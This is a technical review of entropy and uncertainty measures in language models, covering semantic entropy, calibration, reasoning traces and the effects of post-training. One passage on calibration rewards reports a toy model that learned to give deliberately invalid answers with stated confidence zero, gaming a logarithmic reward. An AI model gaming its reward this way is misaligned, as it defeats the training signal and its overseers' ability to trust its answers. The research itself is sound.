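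Other figures suggest problems with how the answers were read. One yes/no question had a semantic entropy of 1.371 bits, although the maximum for two groups is 1 bit. That value corresponds to five replies split into groups of three, one and one, so at least one reply must have been counted as neither "yes" nor "no". On WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, baseline accuracy was between 0% and 8% in four of the seven pairings. Guessing would score about 50%, so the scoring probably missed many valid answers.

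The gains in accuracy don't show how much the entropy contributed, because a larger model should do better on almost any questions it receives. In one pairing, the method passed on 80% of the questions in one test, and Mudgal didn't check whether passing on the same number at random would have worked as well. The samples were also small, at 20 to 50 questions per test. The same 360-million-parameter model scored 70% on WinoGrande in one pairing and 40% in another.

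The study therefore doesn't settle whether token entropy fails in small models. When replies are single letters, tokens and answers have the same distribution, so semantic entropy can't detect uncertainty that is missing from the token distribution if both are measured with the same prompt and settings.

### Questions whose right answer is a spread

A well-informed model should have an answer entropy near zero for most factual questions. When asked to roll a die, however, an ideal model would give each number a probability of 1/6, so a system that rejects high-entropy answers would reject the model's reply.

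Toney-Wails and Wails tested whether models produce such distributions when the prompt makes the randomness explicit, for example by asking for a "fair" die or a card chosen "uniformly at random". The table shows the entropy in bits for the plain prompt, then for the explicit one.

| Request | Theoretical entropy | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll a die | 2.58 | 0.28 → 0.45 | 1.24 → 1.16 |
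| Play rock, paper, scissors | 1.59 | 1.29 → 0.66 | 0.50 → 0.15 |
| Pick a playing card | 5.70 | 2.44 → 3.49 | 0.29 → 0.06 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 5.29 | 0.89 → 2.98 | 0.14 → 1.1 |

The explicit prompts moved the entropy closer to the theoretical value in some cases and further away in others. With the explicit prompt for a card, DeepSeek chose the seven of hearts every time. Every reply was valid, and in follow-up conversations both models described the correct probabilities, so this knowledge was available to them but did not shape the distribution of their answers.

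Some of the shortfall comes from the measurement. Names of cards and plays can take several tokens, and the companies report alternative tokens only at each step of the sequence the model produced. The entropy over complete answers may therefore be higher than the table shows. This matters less for dice, where each answer is a single digit.

The DeepSeek results for dice have a problem similar to Mudgal's. With the plain prompt, the average probability of the chosen number was 0.3, yet all five samples were "4", which should happen less than 1% of the time. This may be because the company samples at a lower temperature than the one it uses to report log-probabilities. If so, the reported entropy doesn't describe the distribution that produced the replies.

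A model can have the correct entropy but the wrong distribution. *Language Model Probabilities Are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering et al., 2025) uses problems such as drawing a marble from a bag of 17 red and 99 blue ones. The correct entropy is 0.60 bits, but a model that swapped the two colors' probabilities would have the same entropy. Toney-Wails and Wails recommend measuring separately whether a reply is valid and whether its probability matches the target.

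### Separating ambiguity from missing knowledge

Ambiguous requests can also have more than one right answer. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, a model might give Tbilisi and Atlanta a probability of 0.5 each. If the user adds that they mean the country and the entropy falls from 1 bit to zero, the ambiguity caused all of the original entropy. If the entropy stays at 1 bit, the model doesn't know the answer. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) describes a method by Hou and colleagues that applies this idea by generating several clarified versions of a prompt and combining the model's answers to them.

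Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, tried to make the separation inside the model. They studied prompts that contain a few solved examples of a task followed by a new question. On one theory, the model infers from the examples $D$ what the task is, and then answers the question $x$ accordingly. If $\phi$ stands for the inferred task, the total entropy splits in the same way as in the earlier equation for model parameters:

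$$H(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[H(y \mid x, \phi)\big] + I(y;\phi \mid x, D)$$

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains once the task is fixed, and the second is uncertainty about the task. To estimate the first term, Chung and colleagues needed something inside the model that represents $\phi$.

One method uses attention heads to split a model's output entropy into ambiguity and missing knowledge. The researchers first gave the model examples with shuffled labels, which usually lower its accuracy. They then replaced one head's output at a time with its average from correctly labelled prompts, and selected the 20 heads whose replacement did most to restore the right answer. For each new prompt, they added up these heads' outputs at the last token to get a "self-function vector". Adding this vector to the hidden state a third of the way through the network should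 strengthen the model's commitment to the task it has inferred. The researchers took the entropy of the resulting prediction as the ambiguity, and the rest of the total entropy as missing knowledge.

The estimate is less exact than the equation. The equation averages over many possible tasks, but Chung and colleagues used a single vector per prompt after finding that averaging over several made little difference. Adding a vector may also raise the entropy, so their estimate can be negative even though mutual information can't. They acknowledge uncertainty about how well the vectors capture the range of tasks a model treats as possible.

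The test of the method used multiple-choice questions built from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and varied ambiguity and unfamiliarity separately. Giving more of the examples wrong labels made the task more ambiguous. Rephrasing the final question and inserting special characters made it less familiar without changing its meaning. A good measure of ambiguity should rise with the number of wrong labels and stay the same when the question is altered in these ways. The table shows rank correlations for ordinary output entropy and for the ambiguity estimate.

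| Model | Wrong labels, output entropy | Wrong labels, ambiguity estimate | Altered question, output entropy | Altered question, ambiguity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.177 | 0.167 | 0.213 | 0.148 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.385 | 0.424 | 0.115 | 0.076 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.734 | 0.798 | 0.081 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.737 | 0.751 | 0.295 | 0.289 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.546 | 0.657 | −0.039 | −0.021 |

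The estimate usually did better than plain entropy, but often only slightly. In Qwen2.5-7B the two were almost the same, and both responded to changes that should not have affected ambiguity. In another test, the questions had two right answers, and the researchers varied how many of the examples also had two. The correlation rose from 0.514 with plain entropy to 0.640 with the estimate in LLaMA2-7B, but only from 0.426 to 0.435 in LLaMA2-13B.

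Chung and colleagues also used the method to detect wrong answers. For LLaMA2-7B on school arithmetic problems, its AUROC was 0.749, compared with 0.554 for output entropy. But its correlation with the share of wrong labels there was −0.02, so its advantage in detecting errors apparently did not come from the ambiguity it was meant to measure. On news classification, where that correlation was 0.746, it detected errors about as well as output entropy did (0.845 against 0.843).

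*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not require finding $\phi$ inside the model. The method adds extra questions to the prompt, chosen to give an upper bound on the ambiguity and therefore a lower bound on the missing knowledge. Chung and colleagues used this method in simple artificial tasks to choose their tests. In larger models, wrong labels mainly raised the ambiguity and unfamiliar questions mainly raised the missing knowledge. In smaller models, the two changed together.

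*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* attributes to Kirchhof and colleagues a more basic objection, that the two categories "contradict each other and lose their meaning" in open-ended conversation. Aleatoric uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that more information can't reduce, but a model can resolve ambiguity about which Georgia the user means by asking. For a chatbot, knowing what would reduce the uncertainty (a question to the user, a search or neither) may be more useful than classifying it.

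### How truncation and averaging change the figure

Researchers who use commercial models usually see only the most probable tokens at each step, and they treat the missing ones in different ways. The distribution described earlier, with one token at 0.8 and 84 others sharing 0.2, has an entropy of 2 bits. Counting all tokens outside the top 20 as a single "other" token, as in the study by Toney-Wails and Wails, gives 1.07 bits. Rescaling the top 20 probabilities to add up to 1 gives 0.53 bits, and rescaling only the top five gives 0.12 bits. Both methods can only lower the entropy, and they lower it most when many unlikely tokens together hold a substantial share of the probability.

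Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, measured this effect in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, on graduate-level science questions. They rescaled the visible probabilities and averaged the entropy over each solution. As the number of visible tokens rose from five to 20, average entropy rose from 0.685 to 0.884 bits for correct answers and from 0.763 to 1.001 bits for wrong ones. The gap between correct and wrong answers, relative to their spread, hardly changed, so truncation did little harm to comparisons within one set-up. But wrong answers measured with five tokens had lower average entropy than correct answers measured with 20, so a threshold from one set-up would fail in another.

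A single entropy value for a whole reply also depends on how the token entropies are combined. The table compares the average, maximum and sum for three hypothetical replies. Wherever the next token in these replies is uncertain, there are two equally likely options.

| Reply | Average | Maximum | Sum | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, one choice that decides the answer | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
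| 100 tokens, one choice that decides the answer | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 tokens, three choices of wording only | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The average falls as predictable text is added, as it did with the counting sequences in Gemma 4's reasoning. Predictable text doesn't lower the maximum, but a single choice of wording can raise it, and a long reply has more such choices. The sum equals the answer entropy in the first two replies only because their wording is fixed. All three measures are at least as high for the last reply as for the others, although it is the only one whose answer is certain.

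### Entropy along a chain of reasoning

In step-by-step reasoning, a few tokens at the end state an answer that hundreds or thousands of earlier tokens have largely determined. Studies of token entropy in such solutions seem to conflict. Entropy falls at similar rates in right and wrong solutions, yet it rises sharply where errors begin, and in some models low average entropy indicates that an answer is probably right. Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the studies averaged and compared.

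The evidence for a similar fall is thin. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* illustrates it with a single figure, without a statistical test, for two Qwen models that had no special training in reasoning. Repetition is still a plausible explanation for the fall in wrong solutions, because repeated text is easy to predict, so entropy can fall while the solution makes no progress. GPT-5, acting as judge, classified 58% of the wrong solutions from five Qwen models as having broken down in some way, such as by repeating themselves or drifting to another problem. One model was still restating the same identity at step 245.

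*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* looked at individual errors. The researchers split DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's solutions to competition problems into paragraphs and used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to mark paragraphs that introduced an error. Over 85% of errors began in the first 30% of the solution. When they lined up the solutions where the error began, average entropy showed a clear spike there compared with nearby paragraphs.

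After the error, the model usually continued with reasoning consistent with its mistake. In 43.5% of the wrong solutions, only one paragraph counted as invalid. Most of a wrong solution can therefore look as orderly as a right one, and a brief spike in entropy is hard to see in an average over many solutions. For example, if entropy is normally 0.3 bits per token and rises to 0.8 in one paragraph, which is equally likely to be any of the first 15, the average across solutions rises by only about 0.03 bits at each of those paragraphs.

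Most entropy spikes can be false alarms even if entropy spikes where errors begin. If a solution has 50 paragraphs and one error, and entropy spikes at the error and at 10% of the other paragraphs, about five out of six spikes are false alarms. Some spikes may mark useful checks. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs* found that when Qwen models processed reasoning written by other models, those that learned well from the text had higher entropy at words such as "Wait" than at other tokens. In a separate test, four reasoning models sometimes expressed doubt when there was no visible error. GPT-5 judged that the reasoning was wrong in only about 24% of those cases.

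*Dissecting Failure Dynamics* tested whether errors were inevitable by returning to the last valid paragraph of each failed solution and having the model continue from there several times. In more than 20% of failed solutions, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. The answer was not yet settled at that point and depended on which tokens the model sampled. In the other failures, no continuation succeeded, which suggests that the model would usually have gone wrong whichever tokens it sampled.

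GUARD is a correction method based on these results. When entropy is unusually high at the start of a paragraph, it generates three short continuations, two of which begin with a prompt to reconsider, and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. Using high entropy to find risky points fits the evidence, but low entropy is a less reliable basis for choosing a continuation because the model can also continue a mistaken line of reasoning with low entropy.

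Sharma and Chopra compared whole solutions to different questions rather than points within one solution. They let models make up to four successive attempts at each question, each with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and averaged token entropy over the first attempt. The model could stop after that attempt if the average was below a threshold, which they set at the average entropy of correct answers. The table shows their results on the science questions. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by their typical spread.

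| Model | Entropy when right | Entropy when wrong | Size of Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.403 | 0.558 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.576 | 0.728 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.864 | 1.025 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.242 | 0.255 | 0.19 |

If entropy follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a *d* of 0.8 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, and 0.19 to about 0.55. Entropy is therefore a useful but far from decisive signal in the first three models, and close to chance in Llama. The differences were often larger on competition mathematics, with a *d* of up to 1.95, but each of those tests had only 30 questions. GPT-OSS-120B got about four wrong on one of them, too few for a reliable average.

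Sharma and Chopra report that early stopping saved 27% to 51% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. Both claims need qualification. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions, such as 11 out of 30 or 100 out of 198, so they appear to be the share of questions on which the model could stop early. A model that stops after the first attempt still uses tokens on that attempt, so if all four attempts are equally long, the real saving is three-quarters of the reported figure.

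The accuracy figures have a similar problem. For GPT-OSS-20B on the science questions, Sharma and Chopra report 94% accuracy below the threshold, but they count accuracy after all four attempts. A separate analysis of the first attempt found about 80% accuracy below the threshold and 41% above it. Entropy still separates the two groups well, but 80% is the more relevant figure because a model that stops early gives its first answer. Stopping early probably reduces accuracy somewhat. On one set of mathematics problems, Sharma and Chopra report an accuracy loss of 0% for this model in one table and 2% in another.

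They attribute the difference between Llama and the other models to reinforcement learning and similar training for reasoning. Other results from the study fit this account. Over four attempts, Llama's entropy fell in parallel for right and wrong answers, much as it did in the two Qwen models without reasoning training. Over ten attempts by GPT-OSS-20B, entropy stayed lower for right answers, averaging 0.799 compared with 1.069 for wrong ones.

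But the models also differ in architecture, size and training data, and Sharma and Chopra tested Llama only on the science questions. They also averaged entropy over the whole text, so their result doesn't rule out a useful signal at the answer itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller relative, the entropy over four answer letters predicted errors fairly well. Training for reasoning doesn't guarantee a reliable signal either, as Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found with a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model on competition mathematics. Isolating the effect of training requires comparing the same model before and after it, on the same questions.

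## What post-training does to output entropy

Output entropy usually falls when developers turn a base model into an assistant, and the model can then make many more errors at the same entropy than it did before. Prediction training minimises average surprise, which is lowest when the model gives each continuation the probability with which it occurs in the training text. Preference and reward training favour outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly, and do not require the model's probabilities to match how often continuations occur.

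Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 100 questions, of which 60 have the answer A and 40 have the answer B. Prediction training pushes the probability of A towards 0.6, which is calibrated and gives the output distribution an entropy of 0.97 bits. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for each right answer, a model that answers A 60% of the time is right on average on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of the questions, while a model that always answers A is right on 60%. The reward therefore favours zero entropy, even though the model has no more information about the questions than before.

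*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the case for calibration from tokens to the meanings of answers. According to its theory, a model trained by prediction, including fine-tuning on example answers, should be calibrated on familiar kinds of question if the model can predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after preference or reward training, but doesn't rule it out.

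### Why reward alone removes entropy

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that a model gives the reply $y$, and $r(y)$ the reward for that reply. The expected reward is a weighted average of the individual rewards, so it cannot exceed the largest of them:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \le \max_y r(y)$$

The two sides are equal only if all the probability is on the best replies. If there is a single best reply, the optimal model always gives it, so its entropy is zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

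Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best distribution, one sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the sum of the probabilities at 1:

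$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is the total that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Every reply the starting model could give keeps some probability, and replies with equal rewards keep their original relative probabilities. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) splits the penalty into an entropy bonus and a reward for text that is likely under the starting model.

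The penalty prevents total collapse but does not preserve calibration. In the example, A earns an average reward of 0.6 and B earns 0.4. With $\beta = 1$, the best probability for A is 0.65. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.92 and the entropy is 0.41 bits, although A is still right 60% of the time. In a calibrated base model choosing between two answers, an entropy of 0.41 bits would mean that the more likely answer is right 92% of the time.

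Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence. On that reading, the updated probabilities match real frequencies only if the reward reflects the actual strength of the evidence, and a rater's preference for a confident tone doesn't reflect that. The formula also describes the end point of training, which real training may never reach, so researchers have to measure how far entropy falls in practice.

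### How far the choices narrow

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, convert average output entropy into a branching factor, the number of equally likely options per token that would have the same entropy:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}[H_t]\right)$$

The entropies are in nats and $N$ is the length of the reply. A branching factor of 1 means there is effectively only one possible next token at each step. Yang and colleagues sampled 50 replies per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, using a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

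The branching factor of post-trained models was typically two to five times smaller than that of their base models. The difference was largest at the start of a reply, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2, equivalent to a drop in entropy from about 2.5 nats to 0.2. On science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, however, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had nearly the same branching factor before and after post-training (1.31 and 1.28). A low temperature concentrates the base model's probability on fewer tokens, and a worked solution may leave little choice at most tokens.

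Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mainly steers a model toward low-entropy continuations that the base model can already produce. They had the base Llama 3 70B write replies, with the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplying one word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the base model's branching factor dropped soon afterwards. A few words in the style of an assistant, such as "Sure", can bring a base model close to an assistant's entropy without any change to its weights.

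The experiment does not show that style alone causes the drop. The smaller model supplied words exactly where the base model was uncertain, and choosing any particular word there might make the rest of the text more predictable. Replacing those words with ones sampled from the base model would test this. The result is consistent with Du and colleagues' finding that post-training leaves entropy neurons almost unchanged, since a change of context can lower entropy without changing the last layer.

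### Which stage lowers entropy

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict example answers. These answers vary less than internet text, so a model that matches them well will have lower entropy. Many developers then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning often follows.

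In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured token entropy in the base version of Mistral-7B, an SFT version, and Zephyr, which adds DPO. Each model answered 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, choosing the most likely token at each step and generating at most 100 tokens per answer. Mean entropy fell from 1.175 nats to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so DPO accounted for about 70% of the total fall.

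To compare whole responses, Liu sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those that had enough pairs of adjacent characters in common. The share of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO. The average entropy over the groups fell by 13%, from 2.170 to 1.897 nats, and token entropy fell by 34%, yet Liu concludes that DPO collapses the differences between responses while token entropy largely survives. The entropy over groups of ten samples can be at most 2.303 nats, so the base model was already near the maximum and the true fall may be larger.

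Liu calculated token entropies from only the ten most probable tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, which probably understates entropy most for the base model. The models ran in a compressed 4-bit form. Each model also generated its own text, so part of the fall in entropy may come from different answers rather than from sharper predictions at the same point in the same answer.

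Qwen3-14B showed a much stronger collapse: all ten answers formed one group for 1% of questions in the base version and 28.5% in the post-trained version. The 28.5% figure depends on the method. Answers were limited to 40 tokens, and raising the limit to 200 tokens cut the rate from 32% to 8% on a subset of 50 questions. When Liu grouped answers by whether each implied the other, as in semantic entropy, the rate on the full set of 200 questions was only 6% to 9%. Semantic entropy is zero by definition when all ten answers fall into one group, but token entropy still weakly detected errors in those cases, with an AUROC of 0.603.

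Other studies put most of the loss at a different stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. The researchers drew 16 replies per prompt and compared numerical representations of the replies to measure how much they differed in meaning. The table compares their results with Liu's token entropies, Liu's response entropies for the Tulu 3 series, and branching factors that Yang and colleagues measured on story writing. The last two columns show the model after preference training and after reinforcement learning.

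| Model series | Measure | Base | SFT | Preferences | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Token entropy (nats) | 1.175 | 1.055 | 0.776 | – |
| RLHFlow | Branching factor | 4.05 | 2.35 | 2.17 | – |
| Tulu 3 | Entropy over ten answers (nats) | 2.209 | 2.123 | – | 2.174 |
| Olmo 3 Think | Variety of meaning (% of base) | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Variety of meaning (% of base) | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |

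The measures are not interchangeable, but the table shows that no single stage is always responsible for the drop. In the smaller of two OLMo 2 models, Yang and colleagues found that SFT lowered the branching factor more than DPO did (42% against 21%), while in the larger one DPO had the greater effect (26% against 15%). Karouzos and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the training examples. Olmo 3 Think lost most of its variety when it was trained on reasoning written by just two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, was trained on a broader mixture of examples, and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety.

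Removing the written reasoning from Think's replies at inference time did not restore their variety, so the reasoning format alone cannot explain the loss. Not all of the loss is harmful. On a set of programming problems, 38% of it remained when the researchers compared only correct programs, so most of it came from eliminating wrong ones. On an instruction-following test, 83% remained. Lower entropy can therefore reflect better answers, fewer ways of giving them, or both.

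Four of the models in the study, and two later versions, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. This does not necessarily contradict the derivation, because training had not taken them far towards the optimum. They answered only 49% to 61% of school arithmetic problems correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model. In the Instruct version, the reinforcement-learning stage removed 37% of the base model's variety on the same problems.

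### Rewarding correct solutions

Reasoning models usually learn from problems whose answers a program can check. A common method, GRPO, samples several solutions to each problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Training then makes the tokens of above-average solutions more likely and those of below-average solutions less likely.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Before training, the model generally gave its correct responses a higher average log-probability per token than its wrong ones. Training raised both averages and narrowed the gap between them, so the model's confidence distinguished correct responses from wrong ones less clearly.

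Jin and colleagues added a term $\alpha H$ to the training objective, where $H$ is the average token entropy, and varied $\alpha$. Negative values, which reward low entropy, made the overconfidence worse and narrowed the gap further. Positive values eased both effects. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison because $\alpha$ changes while the training problems and the correctness reward stay the same. However, it doesn't establish how much the change affects error detection. A smaller gap need not reduce AUROC if the values within each group also become less spread out, and the wrong responses that remain after training may come from harder problems.

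Better accuracy did not require lower entropy. In another run, the researchers increased the entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, kept rising and eventually exceeded that of the run without the bonus, where entropy collapsed and accuracy levelled off early. Across training, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a programming test to 0.63 on an instruction-following test, so falling entropy is a poor measure of progress.

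Training choices can also determine whether entropy collapses. GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, unlikely tokens in successful solutions could gain more probability, and entropy rose during training instead of falling. Less varied training problems generally led to lower entropy. These choices could therefore make two models differ in entropy even if they have the same knowledge.

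Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning also affects entropy. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), extending SFT from 1 to 5.8 passes through the data lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats on 40 problems. In the Qwen models tested, longer SFT also made the later entropy collapse under GRPO more severe. Low entropy makes the sampled solutions more alike, and if they all receive the same reward, GRPO gets no learning signal because it compares each solution's reward with the group average. This did not happen in the study's DeepSeek models under the same GRPO settings.

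### Calibration before and after

The worry that post-training spoils calibration predates reasoning models. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Kadavath and colleagues and to OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), which it cites as evidence that training on human feedback can collapse a model's output distribution and make it miscalibrated.

Cox and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They sampled 12 answers to each of 1,000 questions at a temperature of 0.6 and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. The table shows how well this variation separated right from wrong answers when all 12 came from one wording of the question, and when two came from each of six paraphrases. The figures are AUROCs, although Cox and colleagues call the result calibration.

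| Questions | Wordings | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1 | 0.875 | 0.792 |
| TriviaQA | 6 | 0.881 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Natural Questions | 6 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model but roughly halved the chat model's disadvantage. The chat model's answers also depended more on the wording. One explanation is that post-training makes a model answer each phrasing consistently, even when a different phrasing would change the answer. Sampling repeatedly from one prompt would then miss part of the model's uncertainty.

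The study does not measure token entropy or calibration in the strict sense. The low temperature may also have hurt the chat model more, since samples from an already narrow distribution will often be identical. Paraphrasing does more than raising the temperature, which Kadavath and colleagues did to restore calibration, because it reveals answers that the model gives almost no probability under the original wording.

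### Low entropy as a goal of training

Some researchers deliberately train models to be more confident. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses low entropy as the only reward and reports better reasoning without any correct answers to learn from. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) uses no reward and instead minimizes token entropy directly as a loss.

This can raise accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 on 70 questions and 0.4 on the other 30. Sampling gives 0.7 × 70 + 0.4 × 30, or 61 right answers on average. If training moves all the probability to the more likely answer on each question, the model gets 70 right. But it now gives its 30 wrong answers with full confidence. Answer entropy used to be slightly higher on those questions (0.97 bits against 0.88), but it is now zero on all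 100, so it can't help identify the errors.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions under which low entropy is a useful signal. The model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems in question. The survey also warns that continued training can produce overconfidence, missing transition words and worse reasoning.

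Training a model to minimise entropy can fail completely, because repetitive text also has low entropy. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that after a few updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way on mathematics problems produced the same character in response to every prompt. The paper favours self-certainty, another measure of how far the token distribution is from uniform, and finds it less prone to this failure. But self-certainty also comes from the model's own predictions, so it provides no independent check for confident errors.

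### Rewarding calibration

Training can also penalise misplaced confidence. Damani and colleagues at MIT proposed a reward of this kind in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

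$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best confidence to state is therefore $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does better by choosing an answer more likely to be right.

A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence but lacks this second property. Its best expected reward is $p - H(p)$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy in nats of a right-or-wrong outcome with probability $p$. This is negative when $p$ is between 0 and about 0.65, so a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, which earns 0, does better. In a toy prediction task, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give invalid answers with a stated confidence of 0 almost every time, and its accuracy and calibration error were both 0. The model trained with the Brier score reached 34.4% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.02.

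*RL-ARC* (2026) uses a similar reward, but also includes the model's stated confidence in its reasoning. Both methods apply to the confidence that the model writes out. Rewarding correct answers still favours concentrating probability on the best one, so a model could learn to state a well-calibrated confidence of 60% while its answer entropy falls towards zero.

A reward can act on the output probabilities themselves. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which the model samples an option $a$ from a fixed list and receives $c_a - p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise, and $p_a$ is the probability that the model gave it. With the standard method for learning from sampled rewards, the average update is

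$$\sum_a p_a\,(c_a - p_a)\,\nabla \log p_a = \sum_a (c_a - p_a)\,\nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla \sum_a (p_a - c_a)^2$$

Each step therefore reduces the Brier score of the output distribution on average. For the 100 questions on which A is right 60% of the time, the average reward is $0.6 - p_A$ for saying A and $0.4 - p_B$ for saying B. Both are zero when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so training no longer pushes the model towards certainty. *Narrow Decision Models* applies a scoring rule directly where the right option is known, which leads to the same optimum without sampling noise. Free-form replies are harder, because $p_a$ would have to include the probability of every wording of the same answer.

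## Entropy and the recognition of the model's own text

Post-training lowers output entropy much more on some text than on other text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's median output entropy at 0.02 nats per token on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. At 0.02 nats, one token has about 99.7% of the probability, while 1.74 nats is equivalent to a choice among nearly six equally likely tokens.

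They argue that post-trained models detect whether they wrote the text they are continuing. A base model learns to predict text written by people, and its predictions never affect what comes next, whereas an assistant's output becomes its own next input. An assistant could therefore benefit from detecting when text is on-policy (generated by the model itself) and making more confident predictions when it is. The two medians can't establish that models do this, because chat replies and web pages also differ in subject, style and format.

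### Separating authorship from format

A chat model receives a conversation with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. In conversations on 30 open-ended topics, five post-trained models all had lower entropy on assistant turns than on user turns. However, a small Qwen model wrote the user turns, so the two kinds of turn differed in authorship as well as role.

To separate them, G. and Lindsey had five models of 27 to 72 billion parameters answer the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?". Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then processed every answer as an assistant turn, as a user turn and as plain text without chat markers. Without having it generate new text, they computed the entropy of its prediction at each token. Llama's average entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats. The assistant format lowered it further and produced the largest gap between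 Llama's own answers and those of the other models.

When each of the five models processed all five sets of answers as assistant turns, every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If each set were equally likely to come out lowest for each model, this would happen by chance about once in 3,000 times. Llama's low entropy on its own answers therefore doesn't seem to be just because they are easy to predict, since the other models would then have low entropy on them too.

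The result goes beyond the fact that a model's own words surprise it less. If one model writes a token from a distribution $q$ and another predicts it with a distribution $p$, the reader's average surprise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim q}[-\log p(v)] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds to the surprise whenever the two distributions differ. The reader's entropy, $H(p)$, depends only on the text so far, so lower entropy on a model's own answers means that something in the earlier text makes the model's later predictions more concentrated.

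The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on all the answers, and format affected it only modestly. But the post-trained version had written the answers labelled as Llama's, so this control doesn't show whether the base model responds to its own text.

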